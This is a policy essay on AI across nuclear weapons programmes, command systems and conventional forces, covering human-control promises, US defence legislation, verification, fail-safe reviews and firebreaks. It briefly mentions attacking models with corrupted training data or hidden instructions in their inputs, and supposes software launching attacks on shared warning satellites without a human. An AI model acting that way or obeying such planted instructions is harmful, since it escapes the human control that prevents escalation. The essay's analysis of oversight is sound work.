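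Personnel screening belongs to every layer, since people with access to warheads, missiles, codes and command posts must all be trustworthy. Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* presents it as a case where AI could strengthen human control. The Pentagon's Personnel Reliability Program continuously evaluates people with such access and can disqualify them for reasons including debt, drug misuse, criminal conduct and security violations. This produces more information than staff can easily read, so Lin suggests that AI flag items for a person to review. AI could also help confirm people's identity at entrances, for example by recognising their walk.

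The proposal meets several of Lin's criteria. It leaves time for review, employers and banks do similar work, and the staff can carry on without the program. The difficulty is getting ground truth, because if the program flags a sergeant as unreliable and the Air Force transfers him or her to other work, nobody will learn whether the flag was right. People who fear a flag may also hide a drinking problem or avoid a doctor, which would make the screening worse. Checking identity is easier to defend, because a guard can compare the result with a face and a badge.

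### Satellites, networks and missiles with two jobs

According to the Nautilus Institute, American warning satellites send data to commanders in several regions as well as to the centres that watch for a nuclear attack on the United States. Regional commanders use the same data to defend troops against conventional missiles. Communications satellites and networks also increasingly serve both nuclear and conventional forces. In a 2024 interview reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can JADC2 Help the Air Force Build a New Nuclear Command*, Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara recalled that the nuclear command system was "completely separate" early in his career. He wanted the new system to draw on joint all-domain command and control, a Pentagon effort to connect the sensors and weapons of all the services.

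The outer boundary of the nuclear enterprise does not work for systems that also have other uses. A definition that includes everything that helps a state control nuclear weapons takes in a large part of its conventional forces, but limiting the definition to equipment with no other use leaves out the main warning satellites.

Shared networks are useful because a message can take another path when one fails. However, a nuclear message that travels over a conventional network passes through whatever automation that network has, even though Gebara expected "a lot less automation" in nuclear command than in conventional command. The *Nuclear Matters 2020 Handbook* acknowledges that older nuclear systems were hard to attack by computer because they were isolated, and that combining them with other systems will create new weaknesses.

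The handbook also separates the everyday command system from the "thin-line", a smaller set of links that must keep the President connected to senior commanders under any attack. A government could use this division as a boundary, forbidding AI on the thin-line and tolerating it elsewhere. That would protect the President's order better than the decision to give it, because much of what the President knows beforehand would still have come through everyday systems.

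#### Entanglement

The sharing of sensors, communications, bases or vehicles between nuclear and conventional forces is known as entanglement. James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gave the best-known account of its dangers in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018). He starts from a conventional war in which one side attacks satellites, radars or communications that help the other side fight. The attacker may want only to win the conventional war. But the same equipment serves nuclear forces, and Acton describes three ways in which the attack could lead to nuclear use:

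- the victim may take it for preparation for a nuclear attack;
- the victim may fear that it will soon be unable to limit the damage of a nuclear war, for instance because its missile defences need those satellites, and may act before that happens;
- either side may come to believe that its nuclear forces will not survive if it waits, and may use or threaten to use them early.

All of this could happen without AI and without any mistake about the facts. The satellite really is gone, and the dispute is about what caused the loss.

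AI could make an attack on a shared warning satellite more likely, even if neither country used AI in its nuclear command. Lin imagines an AI with authority to launch non-nuclear attacks on satellites that guide conventional weapons. A program that ranked satellites by their value to the enemy's conventional forces would probably put a shared warning satellite near the top because it does so much. Unless programmed to treat that satellite differently, it would recommend one of the most dangerous targets in the war.

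Kimball (2026) warns in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* that if the command networks are joined, a cyberattack on conventional command could look like an attack on the nuclear arsenal. This is Acton's point applied to software. Kimball also warns that a badly configured program, written mainly for conventional operations, could cause accidental nuclear use. That seems much less likely while crews need valid codes and act in pairs. Bad configuration would more plausibly lose or delay a message.

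#### Dual-capable weapons

A dual-capable aircraft or missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional weapon. Dual-capable US fighters include the F-35A. ThePrint's *Strikes on nuclear infra, disinfo nearly sparked nuclear crisis* (2025) summarises estimates by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) that China's DF-26 missile, India's Prithvi and all of Pakistan's missiles are dual-capable. The definition of a delivery vehicle depends on what it carries, so a DF-26 is part of the nuclear enterprise only while it is fitted with a nuclear warhead.

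An image-recognition program might identify a DF-26 correctly 99 times in 100 and still not show whether the missile carries a nuclear or conventional warhead, because it looks the same from outside either way. An officer who reads "DF-26, 99 per cent confidence" could easily mistake that figure for confidence about the warhead. Intelligence about the unit, its guards or its storage site may help identify the warhead type, but that inference should have its own confidence figure.

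### Intelligence tools and the hunt for hidden forces

According to SIPRI (2025), all nine nuclear-armed states are investing in military AI, most of which has no nuclear purpose. Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017, uses computer vision to find objects in images. Shanahan, who led it in its early years, warns that even tools that seem unrelated to nuclear weapons can affect nuclear decisions. Maven's count of the vehicles at a foreign base could reach a nuclear planner, just as a language model's summary could. APLN (2026), a network of security specialists in the Asia-Pacific, describes this kind of intelligence gathering as a peripheral system that feeds NC3.

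One test of whether a tool belongs to NC3 is whether a warning or planning procedure relies on it by name. A broader definition that included every source of information about a possible enemy would cover tools like Maven, but it would also cover newspapers. Maven would usually fail the narrower test, so rules for NC3 would not apply to it even when its output mattered a great deal.

#### Finding submarines

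AI that one country uses to find another's nuclear forces belongs to the searching country, so no definition of the target's nuclear enterprise includes it. It still affects that enterprise by lowering pre-launch survivability, one of the four terms in damage expectancy, so a better sensor in one country can make another country's missiles less useful without physically affecting them.

There is little evidence that this has happened to submarines. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) collects warnings from an American laboratory's research centre, a British parliamentary committee and Chinese scholars. These warnings describe fears and possibilities but no measured improvement in detection. Navies keep their detection rates secret, so the missing figures do not rule out progress. The *Nuclear Matters 2020 Handbook*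 called American missile submarines "very difficult to track", but the US government, which owns the submarines, published the handbook and would be expected to describe them that way.

There is some reason to doubt that AI will make missile submarines easy to track. AI can pick a faint signal out of noise only if a sensor has recorded it. Programs also have few recordings of a rival's missile submarines on patrol to learn from. Even after detecting a submarine, the hunter has to keep following it, because at 10 kilometres an hour it could be anywhere within 240 kilometres a day later, an area of about 180,000 square kilometres.

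A country that wanted to destroy the other side's submarines before they could retaliate would also have to find all of them at the same time. If the chance of locating each boat is independent of the others, the results are:

| Chance of locating each submarine | One submarine at sea | Four submarines at sea |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 50% | 6% |
| 90% | 90% | 66% |

A moderate improvement in detection would therefore threaten Britain, which may have only one armed submarine at sea, long before it threatened the United States. But assuming that each submarine would be detected independently makes a larger fleet look safer than it may be, because boats of the same class make similar sounds, and a program that learned to recognise one might find the others too.

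#### Finding mobile missiles

Missiles on lorries are easier for AI to monitor, because satellites photograph roads and bases every day and software can search the images much faster than people can. Such a search works best on fixed sites with a distinctive layout. A launcher that moves at night and hides in a tunnel is much harder to find, and it may have left by the time an analyst confirms the image.

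Shanahan regards reliable tracking of mobile missiles or submarines as especially destabilising, because a country that fears losing its weapons has a reason to use them early. Governments may also act on this fear before such tracking is possible. The American research centre in Su and colleagues' survey cited advances in submarine detection as a reason to build road-mobile missiles, which would give the other side another system to track.

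### India's strikes in May 2025

Kimball wrote in September 2026 that autonomous weapons with AI-enabled targeting plans could attack nuclear-related infrastructure and provoke nuclear retaliation, and that India "launched such an attack" in its 2025 war with Pakistan. If India did, it would be the clearest real case of AI in conventional weapons creating a nuclear danger. *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* (Kimball and Liang, 2025) had described the fighting as an exchange of conventionally armed missiles, drones and artillery shells.

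The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) reconstructs the conflict. India struck Nur Khan air base, near the Pakistani capital, at about 2:30 a.m. on 10 May. The base shares a military district with the Strategic Plans Division, which handles nuclear planning, but the division's offices are more than a kilometre away. A rumour that India also hit a suspected nuclear storage site in the Kirana Hills rests on ambiguous video and false reports of radiation, and the Indian Air Force denies it.

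| Part of Kimball's statement | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The target was nuclear-related | Partly. India hit an air base near nuclear planning offices; there is no good evidence that it attacked the offices or a storage site |
| The weapons were autonomous | For some. India reportedly used Harpy and Harop drones, which can seek out radars, mainly against air defences |
| AI guided the targeting | Weak. Su and colleagues state that India's BrahMos cruise missiles had AI-based guidance and target recognition, but their source is a blog post from a Pakistani research institute |

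Whether a target is "nuclear-related" depends partly on the definition. Matt Korda of SIPRI, whom ThePrint quotes, also spoke of strikes on "nuclear-related military infrastructure" and thought that these, together with disinformation, could have turned the conflict into a nuclear crisis. Pakistan uses Mirage aircraft for nuclear delivery, so a broad definition could include many of its air bases. But Kimball's statement is true only if an autonomous or AI-planned weapon was used against a nuclear-related target, and the public evidence does not establish that.

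The danger existed even without AI. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said that the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming BrahMos carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues think such short times give Pakistan a strong incentive to use AI for a faster assessment. Faster software could report the missile's speed and likely target sooner, but, like a radar operator, it could not observe which type of warhead the missile carried.

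### Can rules for one layer contain the risk?

These cases suggest an argument against regulating the layers separately. Shanahan does not set it out in this form, but his article supplies most of it:

1. AI outputs pass from one layer to another, and from conventional forces into nuclear ones.
2. Errors can grow as they pass.
3. The people who receive the outputs may not know that AI helped to produce them.
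4. Therefore, rules for AI in one layer cannot contain the risk.

The claim that outputs cross layers is hard to dispute, since a maintenance record affects a war plan and a satellite image affects a warning assessment. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* makes a similar point, that AI "interacts across nuclear systems" and does not operate as a separate piece of hardware.

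Whether errors grow depends on what happens at each step. They can grow very fast when people count one piece of evidence several times. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival is preparing its missiles for use. An image-recognition program then reports launchers leaving their base, and such a report is five times as likely if the preparations are real. The odds rise from 1:9 to 5:9, or 36 per cent, which is a reasonable conclusion. Now suppose a language model includes the same report in a daily summary, and another program uses the summary to raise its alert level. Someone who takes all three for independent evidence will multiply the odds by five each time:

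| Times the same report counts | Odds | Apparent chance that preparations are real |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 5:9 | 36% |
| Twice | 25:9 | 74% |
| Three times | 125:9 | 93% |

Every program in this example could be working correctly. The error occurred during the handover, when nobody recorded that the three reports came from the same source.

People can also catch errors by comparing the output with evidence that has not passed through the same software. The false alarm of 1979 ended when officers called the radar and satellite sites. Shanahan acknowledges that no current model or simulation captures the whole command system in a real crisis, so nobody knows how often errors would grow and how often people would catch them.

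Ignorance of AI's role is the easiest problem to reduce, since officials can require labels disclosing that role. But an image's label can be lost when an analyst summarizes the image in one sentence of a briefing. The people who would have to preserve the label mostly work in conventional intelligence and may never know that a nuclear planner used their report.

If all three premises hold, rules for a single layer are insufficient, though they may still be useful. One set of rules for everything would not necessarily work better, because the layers differ in ways that matter for any practical rule.

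| Layer | Time to review an AI output | How to test the AI | Worst likely result of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpile programmes | Months or years | Full simulations and partial experiments | A warhead type that does not work |
| Delivery systems | Days in a workshop, none in flight | Bench tests and test flights | A lost or misdirected weapon |
| NC2 | Minutes to weeks | Exercises with deliberately flawed advice | A mistaken order to launch |
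| NC3 | Often only minutes | Recorded launches and simulated attacks | A false warning, or an order that never arrives |

Requiring a person to approve every AI output before use would work badly in both weapons design and early warning. At Los Alamos, it would stop a physicist from running a surrogate model ten thousand times, for almost no gain in safety. In a warning centre, an officer with seconds to approve each radar classification would soon approve them all. It would be more sensible to require checks against full simulations for the surrogate model and two channels with separate software for the warning centre.

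Separate rules also make bans easier. In *AI and Nuclear Weapons*, a presentation to the Pugwash disarmament conference, Lin (2025) says that only a "narrow set" of nuclear uses should be avoided at all costs. A government can ban a narrow set only if it can define the limits of each use.

Ownership is a weaker reason to separate the layers than the other differences are. NNSA is distinct from the armed services, but the Department of the Air Force, which includes the Space Force, operates the bombers and silo missiles and, according to Gebara, holds 75 per cent of NC3 systems. An official there could apply rules to both delivery systems and NC3, but could just as easily let one program serve both without noticing that it had crossed a boundary.

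The best argument for separating the layers is that AI needs different tests in each, but information moves between them. A government could therefore keep separate tests and add a common rule that any AI output entering warning, planning or advice to the President must carry its original source and a way to reach the raw evidence. In the example of the three reports, the analyst would then see that they share one source and stop at 36 per cent. The rule would not help against a rival's submarine-hunting software or an autonomous attack on a shared satellite, because the affected government does not control the AI.

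## What governments have promised about AI in nuclear forces

No treaty limits AI in nuclear forces. Governments have instead promised that people will stay in control. These promises are usually a sentence or two long, so what they cover depends largely on the verb. A promise that a person will decide on nuclear use covers only NC2. If people must also inform the decision, the promise extends to the warning sensors and the officers who interpret them, which are part of NC3. If people must also execute the decision, it covers those who send the order and carry it out.

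### Decide, inform and execute

The Biden administration made the broadest American promise in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, in a passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*. It promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. Covering decisions to end nuclear use matters because software that lost a recall message could cause a strike that the President had cancelled.

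The word "critical" narrows the promise, but it is unclear by how much. Suppose a program discards satellite signals that it attributes to sunlight, and officers see only the rest. One official could call this routine signal processing, while another could call it critical to informing the President, since a discarded signal might have come from a real launch. Su and colleagues find broad agreement among governments on human control, but no clear definition of which actions it must cover.

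In a July 2022 working paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Britain, France and the United States jointly promised "human control and involvement", which is stronger than having a person somewhere in the loop. They kept the phrase "informing and executing". A month earlier, Britain had promised on its own that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", whatever AI its strategic systems use. The British promise isn't limited to the time when a decision is being made, but it doesn't cover the information political leaders receive.

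The clearest Chinese promise dates from November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. By the Chinese account, they stressed the need for "human control, instead of AI, over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This wording is plainer than the American wording but covers much less. It rules out letting AI decide to launch, which neither government had proposed, but does not limit the use of AI in warning, advice or execution.

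Two governments that agreed to keep people in control of "NC3" could also mean different equipment by the term. In China, according to Su and colleagues, it refers mainly to the software and applications of technical command systems, whereas the American term covers infrastructure for everything from monitoring to directing the forces.

France, Pakistan, Britain and the United States also endorsed the Blueprint for Action from a 2024 summit on responsible military AI, which includes a point on human control and involvement in nuclear decisions. It is one of the few commitments that include Pakistan. Retired officers and academics in India have discussed the subject, but not in an official capacity.

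Russia appears to have made no comparable official promise. Su and colleagues rely on Western studies of Russian experts, who broadly favour human control over nuclear use, and report that this view seems to match Russian military thinking for the near term. This is weaker evidence than even a vague government statement, because nobody can hold a government to its analysts' opinions.

In late 2025 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution on the possible risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). More than 110 countries voted for it, more than 40 abstained, and fewer than ten voted against, including the United States and Russia. The resolution is not binding, but it covers all of NC3, not just the launch decision. The American vote did not withdraw the promise the United States made in 2022, but it suggests reluctance to let other countries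 define what that promise means.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

On 20 November 2026, the day after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a new understanding between them. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports three versions of it from one television interview. Bessent said that humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes, that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", and that no major operation should begin "without a human being involved".

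"Involved" is a weak word, because an officer who presses a button to confirm a recommendation is involved even if that officer approves everything. The first version also presupposes that AI will make military decisions. But the understanding covers conventional war, which the 2024 statement did not. If an attack on satellites counts as a major military action, two governments have now agreed that no program should start such an attack alone. Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons, although launching one would surely count as a major military action.

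The account comes only from the American side, and Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. Two months earlier, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House said the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry said that China respected the American choice of term, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). That difference is a reason for caution, because the two governments could easily describe an agreement on military operations differently too.

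During the September visit, Xi spoke of keeping "the development of AI" under human control, as quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). This is a general aim, not a promise about weapons.

### Section 1638 and later American law

The U.S. Congress has been more specific about the layers than any of these statements. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, *Sense of Congress with respect to use of artificial intelligence*, lists opportunities for AI and three things that AI should not compromise.

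| Layer | Opportunity in section 1638 | What AI should not compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Stockpile programmes | Modelling how weapons function | The functioning of weapon systems |
| Delivery systems | None named | The functioning of weapon systems |
| NC2 | More efficient planning, to reduce the risk of collateral damage | "Positive human actions" in carrying out the President's decisions |
| NC3 | More secure strategic communications and early-warning networks | The validation of communications from command authorities |

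"Positive human actions" is more exact than "human in the loop" because it means that nothing happens unless a person acts. A system that launched missiles ten minutes after a president's order unless an officer cancelled the launch would have a person in the loop, but it would break the principle because the launch would go ahead if the officer did nothing. The clause on validation is also useful because it would apply to software that took over the crews' check of launch codes.

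However, the principle applies only after a president has decided. If a program reported with high confidence an attack that was not happening, and the President believed it, officers could validate the President's order by hand, turn their keys and start a nuclear war without violating section 1638. The section mentions early-warning networks only as something AI could make more secure.

It is unclear whether the section covers stockpile programmes. It says AI should not compromise "the integrity of nuclear safeguards" through the functioning of weapon systems, but it does not define a safeguard. If the word means protection against accidental or unauthorised use, it covers a faulty lock but not a dud warhead that AI wrongly certified as working.

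The section is also weak as law because it expresses a "sense of Congress" and a policy that AI "should not" compromise safeguards, but sets no deadline, penalty or duty to report. The Federation of American Scientists cites it and objects that AI creates problems beyond whether a person stays in the loop. The section's main value may be its vocabulary, which a binding law could adopt.

#### The act for fiscal 2026

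The next year's act contained nearly two dozen provisions on AI, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). The five they single out apply to the Pentagon's AI in general, not specifically to nuclear forces.

Section 1533, which could matter most, requires the Pentagon to write a standard framework for assessing AI models by June 2027 and to assess its "major" AI systems by January 2028. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, and systems used purely for research are excluded. A warning program with 200 users could therefore escape assessment, however serious its errors might be. Basumallik and colleagues note more generally that some of the most powerful and consequential systems may have few users. The section also does not cover the weapons laboratories, because they belong to the Department of Energy.

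Section 1535 requires the Pentagon to set up a committee of senior officials by 1 April 2026 to prepare for advanced AI. The committee's work includes guardrails that preserve "appropriate human decision-making", and its report is due by 31 January 2027. By the end of June 2026 there was no public sign that the Pentagon had set it up. Section 1061 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days if it waives its directive on autonomous weapons, and to give its reasons.

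Congress may have to press for all of this. In his January 2026 AI strategy, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accepted that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That rule may be defensible for office software, but the strategy's emphasis on speed is hard to reconcile with the requirement that nuclear weapons always work when ordered and never go off by accident or without authorisation.

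#### The bill for fiscal 2027

Congress was still working on the fiscal 2027 National Defense Authorization Act in December 2026. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the versions that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed by mid-October. According to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026), both chambers released new versions on 8 December.

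The debate over AI in this bill has centred on autonomous weapons, as the title of the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) suggests. In June, O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision meant to ensure that people keep authority over lethal force.

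A separate U.S. Senate bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 8 June, would prohibit an uncrewed platform that lost contact with its operators from choosing new targets by itself. It could still attack targets that an operator had already selected. An uncrewed bomber that lost its radio link would therefore comply if it flew on and dropped nuclear bombs on coordinates an operator had chosen, even though nobody could call it back.

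The same bill would make a named commander responsible for each engagement, however much AI contributed to it, and would require records of targeting data and operators' actions. Investigators could use similar records for nuclear systems to find out whether an officer had examined a recommendation or merely approved it.

### Uses that the promises leave open

The table applies four of the commitments to hypothetical uses of AI. The commitments' texts are so short that a government lawyer could dispute several of the entries.

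| Hypothetical use | Posture Review, 2022 | Biden and Xi, 2024 | Section 1638 | Trump and Xi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software launches missiles by itself after a warning | Breaks it | Breaks it | Breaks it | Breaks it |
| Software labels an attack "confirmed" and nobody re-examines the label | Breaks it | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Staff approve attack options from a language model after a quick look | Unclear | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
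| Software alone checks the codes on a launch order | Probably breaks it | Allowed | Probably breaks it | Allowed |
| An uncrewed bomber patrols with nuclear bombs | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear | Allowed |
| NNSA certifies a new warhead mainly from AI models | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear | Allowed |
| Software starts a conventional attack on a shared warning satellite | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Breaks it, if the attack is "major" |

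All four forbid only the autonomous launch in the first row, the use that governments have least reason to want. Leaders can promise to keep the launch decision without giving up anything they planned to build. Limiting AI in warning or planning would require them to give something up, since militaries hope that AI will make them faster. Su and colleagues expect this desire for speed to push nuclear-armed states towards more AI, and caution that these states' positions on human control may change.

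The gap matters less for stockpile programmes, where scientists have months to check a calculation. A promise of human control would add little because people already sign the assessments. A promise to keep testing physical parts would help, but no government has offered one. The gap in warning is more serious because a false report could lead a president to give an order that satisfies every promise in the table except the first. Even the 2022 wording would help only if officials treated assessing a warning as "critical" and gave officers time to do it.

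### Why inspectors cannot check a promise about software

Lin thinks an agreement to limit warning software would fail because it would be "fundamentally unverifiable". Satellites could photograph the silos and submarines that earlier treaties limited, but most AI work is done indoors by civilian firms. Inspectors who entered a building would also learn little, because they would have to examine the code running on its computers, and a determined government could easily disguise that code's purpose. A country that signed would also forgo useful technology, so Lin advises governments not to rely on mutual limits.

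At a warning centre, for example, inspectors might watch a demonstration in which an alert goes no further until an officer presses a key. After they leave, a technician could install software that forwards the alert after two seconds even if no one presses the key, with no change to the screen or keyboard. Machine learning makes verification harder, because even with a complete copy of a model's parameters, inspectors could not work out how the model would classify an attack unlike any they had tested.

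Some human actions can be checked physically. If two officers must turn keys to close an electrical circuit, an engineer can trace the wires without reading any code. That might let one government show another that people still carry out a launch order. It would not reveal who or what had informed the president, and no nuclear power is likely to let a rival see the wiring of its launch system. Other hardware-based checks also depend on what an inspector can measure, as arms control always has.

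Lin's argument depends partly on how much a government would gain by cheating, which varies with the use of AI. An AI that finds submarines is most valuable if the other side does not know about it, so a government would gain from a secret violation. Automatic retaliation deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, so a government would gain little by promising human control of launches and secretly giving it up. Warning software lies in between, because a country could benefit from faster assessment without telling anyone.

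Governments have kept some unverified arms agreements and broken others. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it. A 1995 protocol banning blinding laser weapons has no inspections either, but governments have largely respected it, probably because such weapons offered them little. Governments probably also have little to gain from letting AI decide on a nuclear launch, so a promise not to do so resembles the laser ban. They would probably have more reason to break a promise not to hunt submarines with AI, as the Soviet Union broke the biological weapons treaty.

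### What governments could do without inspections

Lin calls existing statements of human control useful but insufficient. He supported the Biden administration's political declaration on responsible military AI even though each country could decide what words such as "responsible" and "appropriate" meant. A declaration gives government officials something to cite when a colleague proposes a reckless system, but it may not last, because a new leader can drop it without breaking any law.

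Kimball goes further, proposing that the major nuclear-armed states formally commit to effective human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, ideally in a binding agreement. Making the commitment binding would make it harder to abandon but no easier to check. Kimball's wording also covers only the decisions, so other measures would have to cover the warnings that inform them.

Those other measures include regular reports by military officials on how they use AI in nuclear operations, and independent audits. An auditor with the right security clearance does not face Lin's main obstacle, because a government can order its own forces to hand over the code, test results and maintenance logs. The government would learn from the audit where its own practice fell short. The audit would do much less to reassure a rival, which would have to trust both the auditor and the government.

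Notifying another government of an incident requires no inspection. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Neither step is specifically about nuclear weapons. But if a faulty program sent a drone towards a Chinese warning radar, an American officer could report the fault before Chinese commanders had to guess at the intention. The report would be more credible if the drone then turned back. The channel would not help if nobody noticed the fault or answered the call, and a government could blame software for an attack it had intended.

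Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states first identify which features of AI systems they find destabilising, then set modest goals they can reach soon. One goal could be a shared list of the actions that "human control" covers. Governments could write that list without revealing any code, and even their disagreements over it would be informative.

### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent and periodic examination of a country's nuclear systems, meant to make accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use of the weapons as unlikely as possible. The United States carried out one at the end of the Cold War, and Congress ordered another in the defence act for fiscal 2022. The Nuclear Threat Initiative argues that every nuclear-armed country now needs reviews that take account of AI.

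Earlier reviewers could usually assume that a system behaved as its designers intended, that human judgement remained central, and that engineers could test the technology adequately. The Initiative thinks AI may have undermined all three assumptions. Reviewers would therefore have to do more than inspect the equipment. For a warning tool, they might trace where its data comes from, feed it data from a simulated attack, watch how officers respond, and switch it off to see whether staff can work without it.

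Such a review can cover all four layers and the intelligence tools outside them, unlike any promise about the launch decision. But its purpose limits what reviewers examine. If they are looking for risks of accidental or unauthorised use, they would examine software that distributes weapon codes, but they might have no reason to question a surrogate model that overestimates a warhead's performance, since that error makes the weapon less likely to work.

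The timing of reviews is also a weakness. If reviewers came every five years and engineers retrained a model every three months, the reviewers would examine one version in twenty. Requiring a smaller review after any important change would help. Finding qualified reviewers may be harder than fixing the schedule. The Initiative observes that people who build frontier AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI, so each team would need both kinds of expert and enough time for them to learn from each other.

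### Firebreaks

Kimball wants the nuclear powers to hold technical talks on "firebreaks", automated barriers in command systems that would block AI-enabled actions leading towards nuclear escalation. He does not specify a design, so engineers would have several options.

One option would be a list of protected targets. For example, before a conventional program that ranks enemy satellites by military value could recommend or attack one, separate software would check it against a list of satellites that also serve nuclear warning. A match would stop the process until a senior commander approved the attack in writing. Another option would be a one-way data link, which would let a program on a conventional network send reports to nuclear planners but not alter their systems. Designers could also borrow from stock exchanges, which suspend trading when prices fall too fast. If two automated forces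 began exchanging attacks faster than commanders could follow, the software would pause offensive operations and alert a person.

Each design has drawbacks. A list of protected satellites is only as accurate as the intelligence behind it, and the enemy has a motive to claim that every satellite serves its nuclear forces. A pause during a battle could leave troops undefended, so it should not apply to weapons that shoot down incoming missiles. An enemy who learned what triggers the pause might also try to trigger it.

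Where engineers put a firebreak matters as much as how it works. A false alarm in a firebreak between conventional weapons and nuclear-related targets delays one attack. A false alarm on the path that carries a president's launch order could stop a valid order, so governments committed to "always" would reject a firebreak there. Firebreaks suit NC3 and the conventional systems connected to it, but not stockpile programmes, which have no fast chain of events to interrupt.

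### The Federation's risk-assessment framework

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a common method for judging American AI tools before they enter stockpile stewardship or NC3. The Pentagon's offices for nuclear deterrence and for policy, Strategic Command, the research agency DARPA, and NNSA would write it. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would then apply it. That office and DARPA would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, so that its members would hear about AI risks when they decide on modernisation.

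The framework would cover three kinds of failure:

- Confabulation: evaluators would measure how often a model states false things, under realistic conditions and with data like that of the real task.
- Human reliance on the tool: operators would work with it while tired, distracted or under pressure, to find out whether they still catch its errors.
- Information security: specialists would attack the model and its operators with known methods, such as corrupted training data or hidden instructions in its inputs.

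Evaluators have to combine the results of the first two tests. Suppose a model that summarises warning reports makes a serious false statement in one summary out of 200, and a headquarters reads 40 summaries a day. The headquarters receives a false statement every five days on average. If rested officers catch 90 per cent of them, one gets through every 50 days. If exhausted officers catch only 60 per cent, one gets through every twelve or thirteen days. An evaluator who tested only the model would miss that difference, which would be largest in a crisis, when officers sleep least.

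The framework's tests suit language models better than the other AI in the nuclear enterprise. Evaluators would need to add tests for surrogate models working outside their training data and for the alarm thresholds of missile-warning programs. The framework also names only two of the three layers. It would cover NC2 through decision-support tools, but the drafters would have to add delivery systems for it to cover learned navigation in a cruise missile or the software of an uncrewed bomber.

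The division of work creates further problems. NNSA would help write the framework but only advise on applying it, although half of the framework concerns the stockpile programmes it runs. A Pentagon office has no obvious authority over a model at Los Alamos, so NNSA would have to run the assessments there. Strategic Command would assess tools it wants to use. It knows the operating conditions better than anyone, but it has a reason to be lenient, so reviewers from outside the command should be able to repeat its tests.

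| | Fail-safe review | Firebreak | Risk-assessment framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it works | Every few years | While the system is running | Before a tool enters service |
| Stockpile programmes | Only where an error could lead to accidental or unauthorised use | No | Yes |
| Delivery systems | Same limit | Some, mainly autonomous conventional weapons | Not named |
| NC2 | Yes | By returning a decision to a commander | Through decision-support tools |
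| NC3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Consent of a rival | Not needed | Not needed, though talks would help | Not needed |
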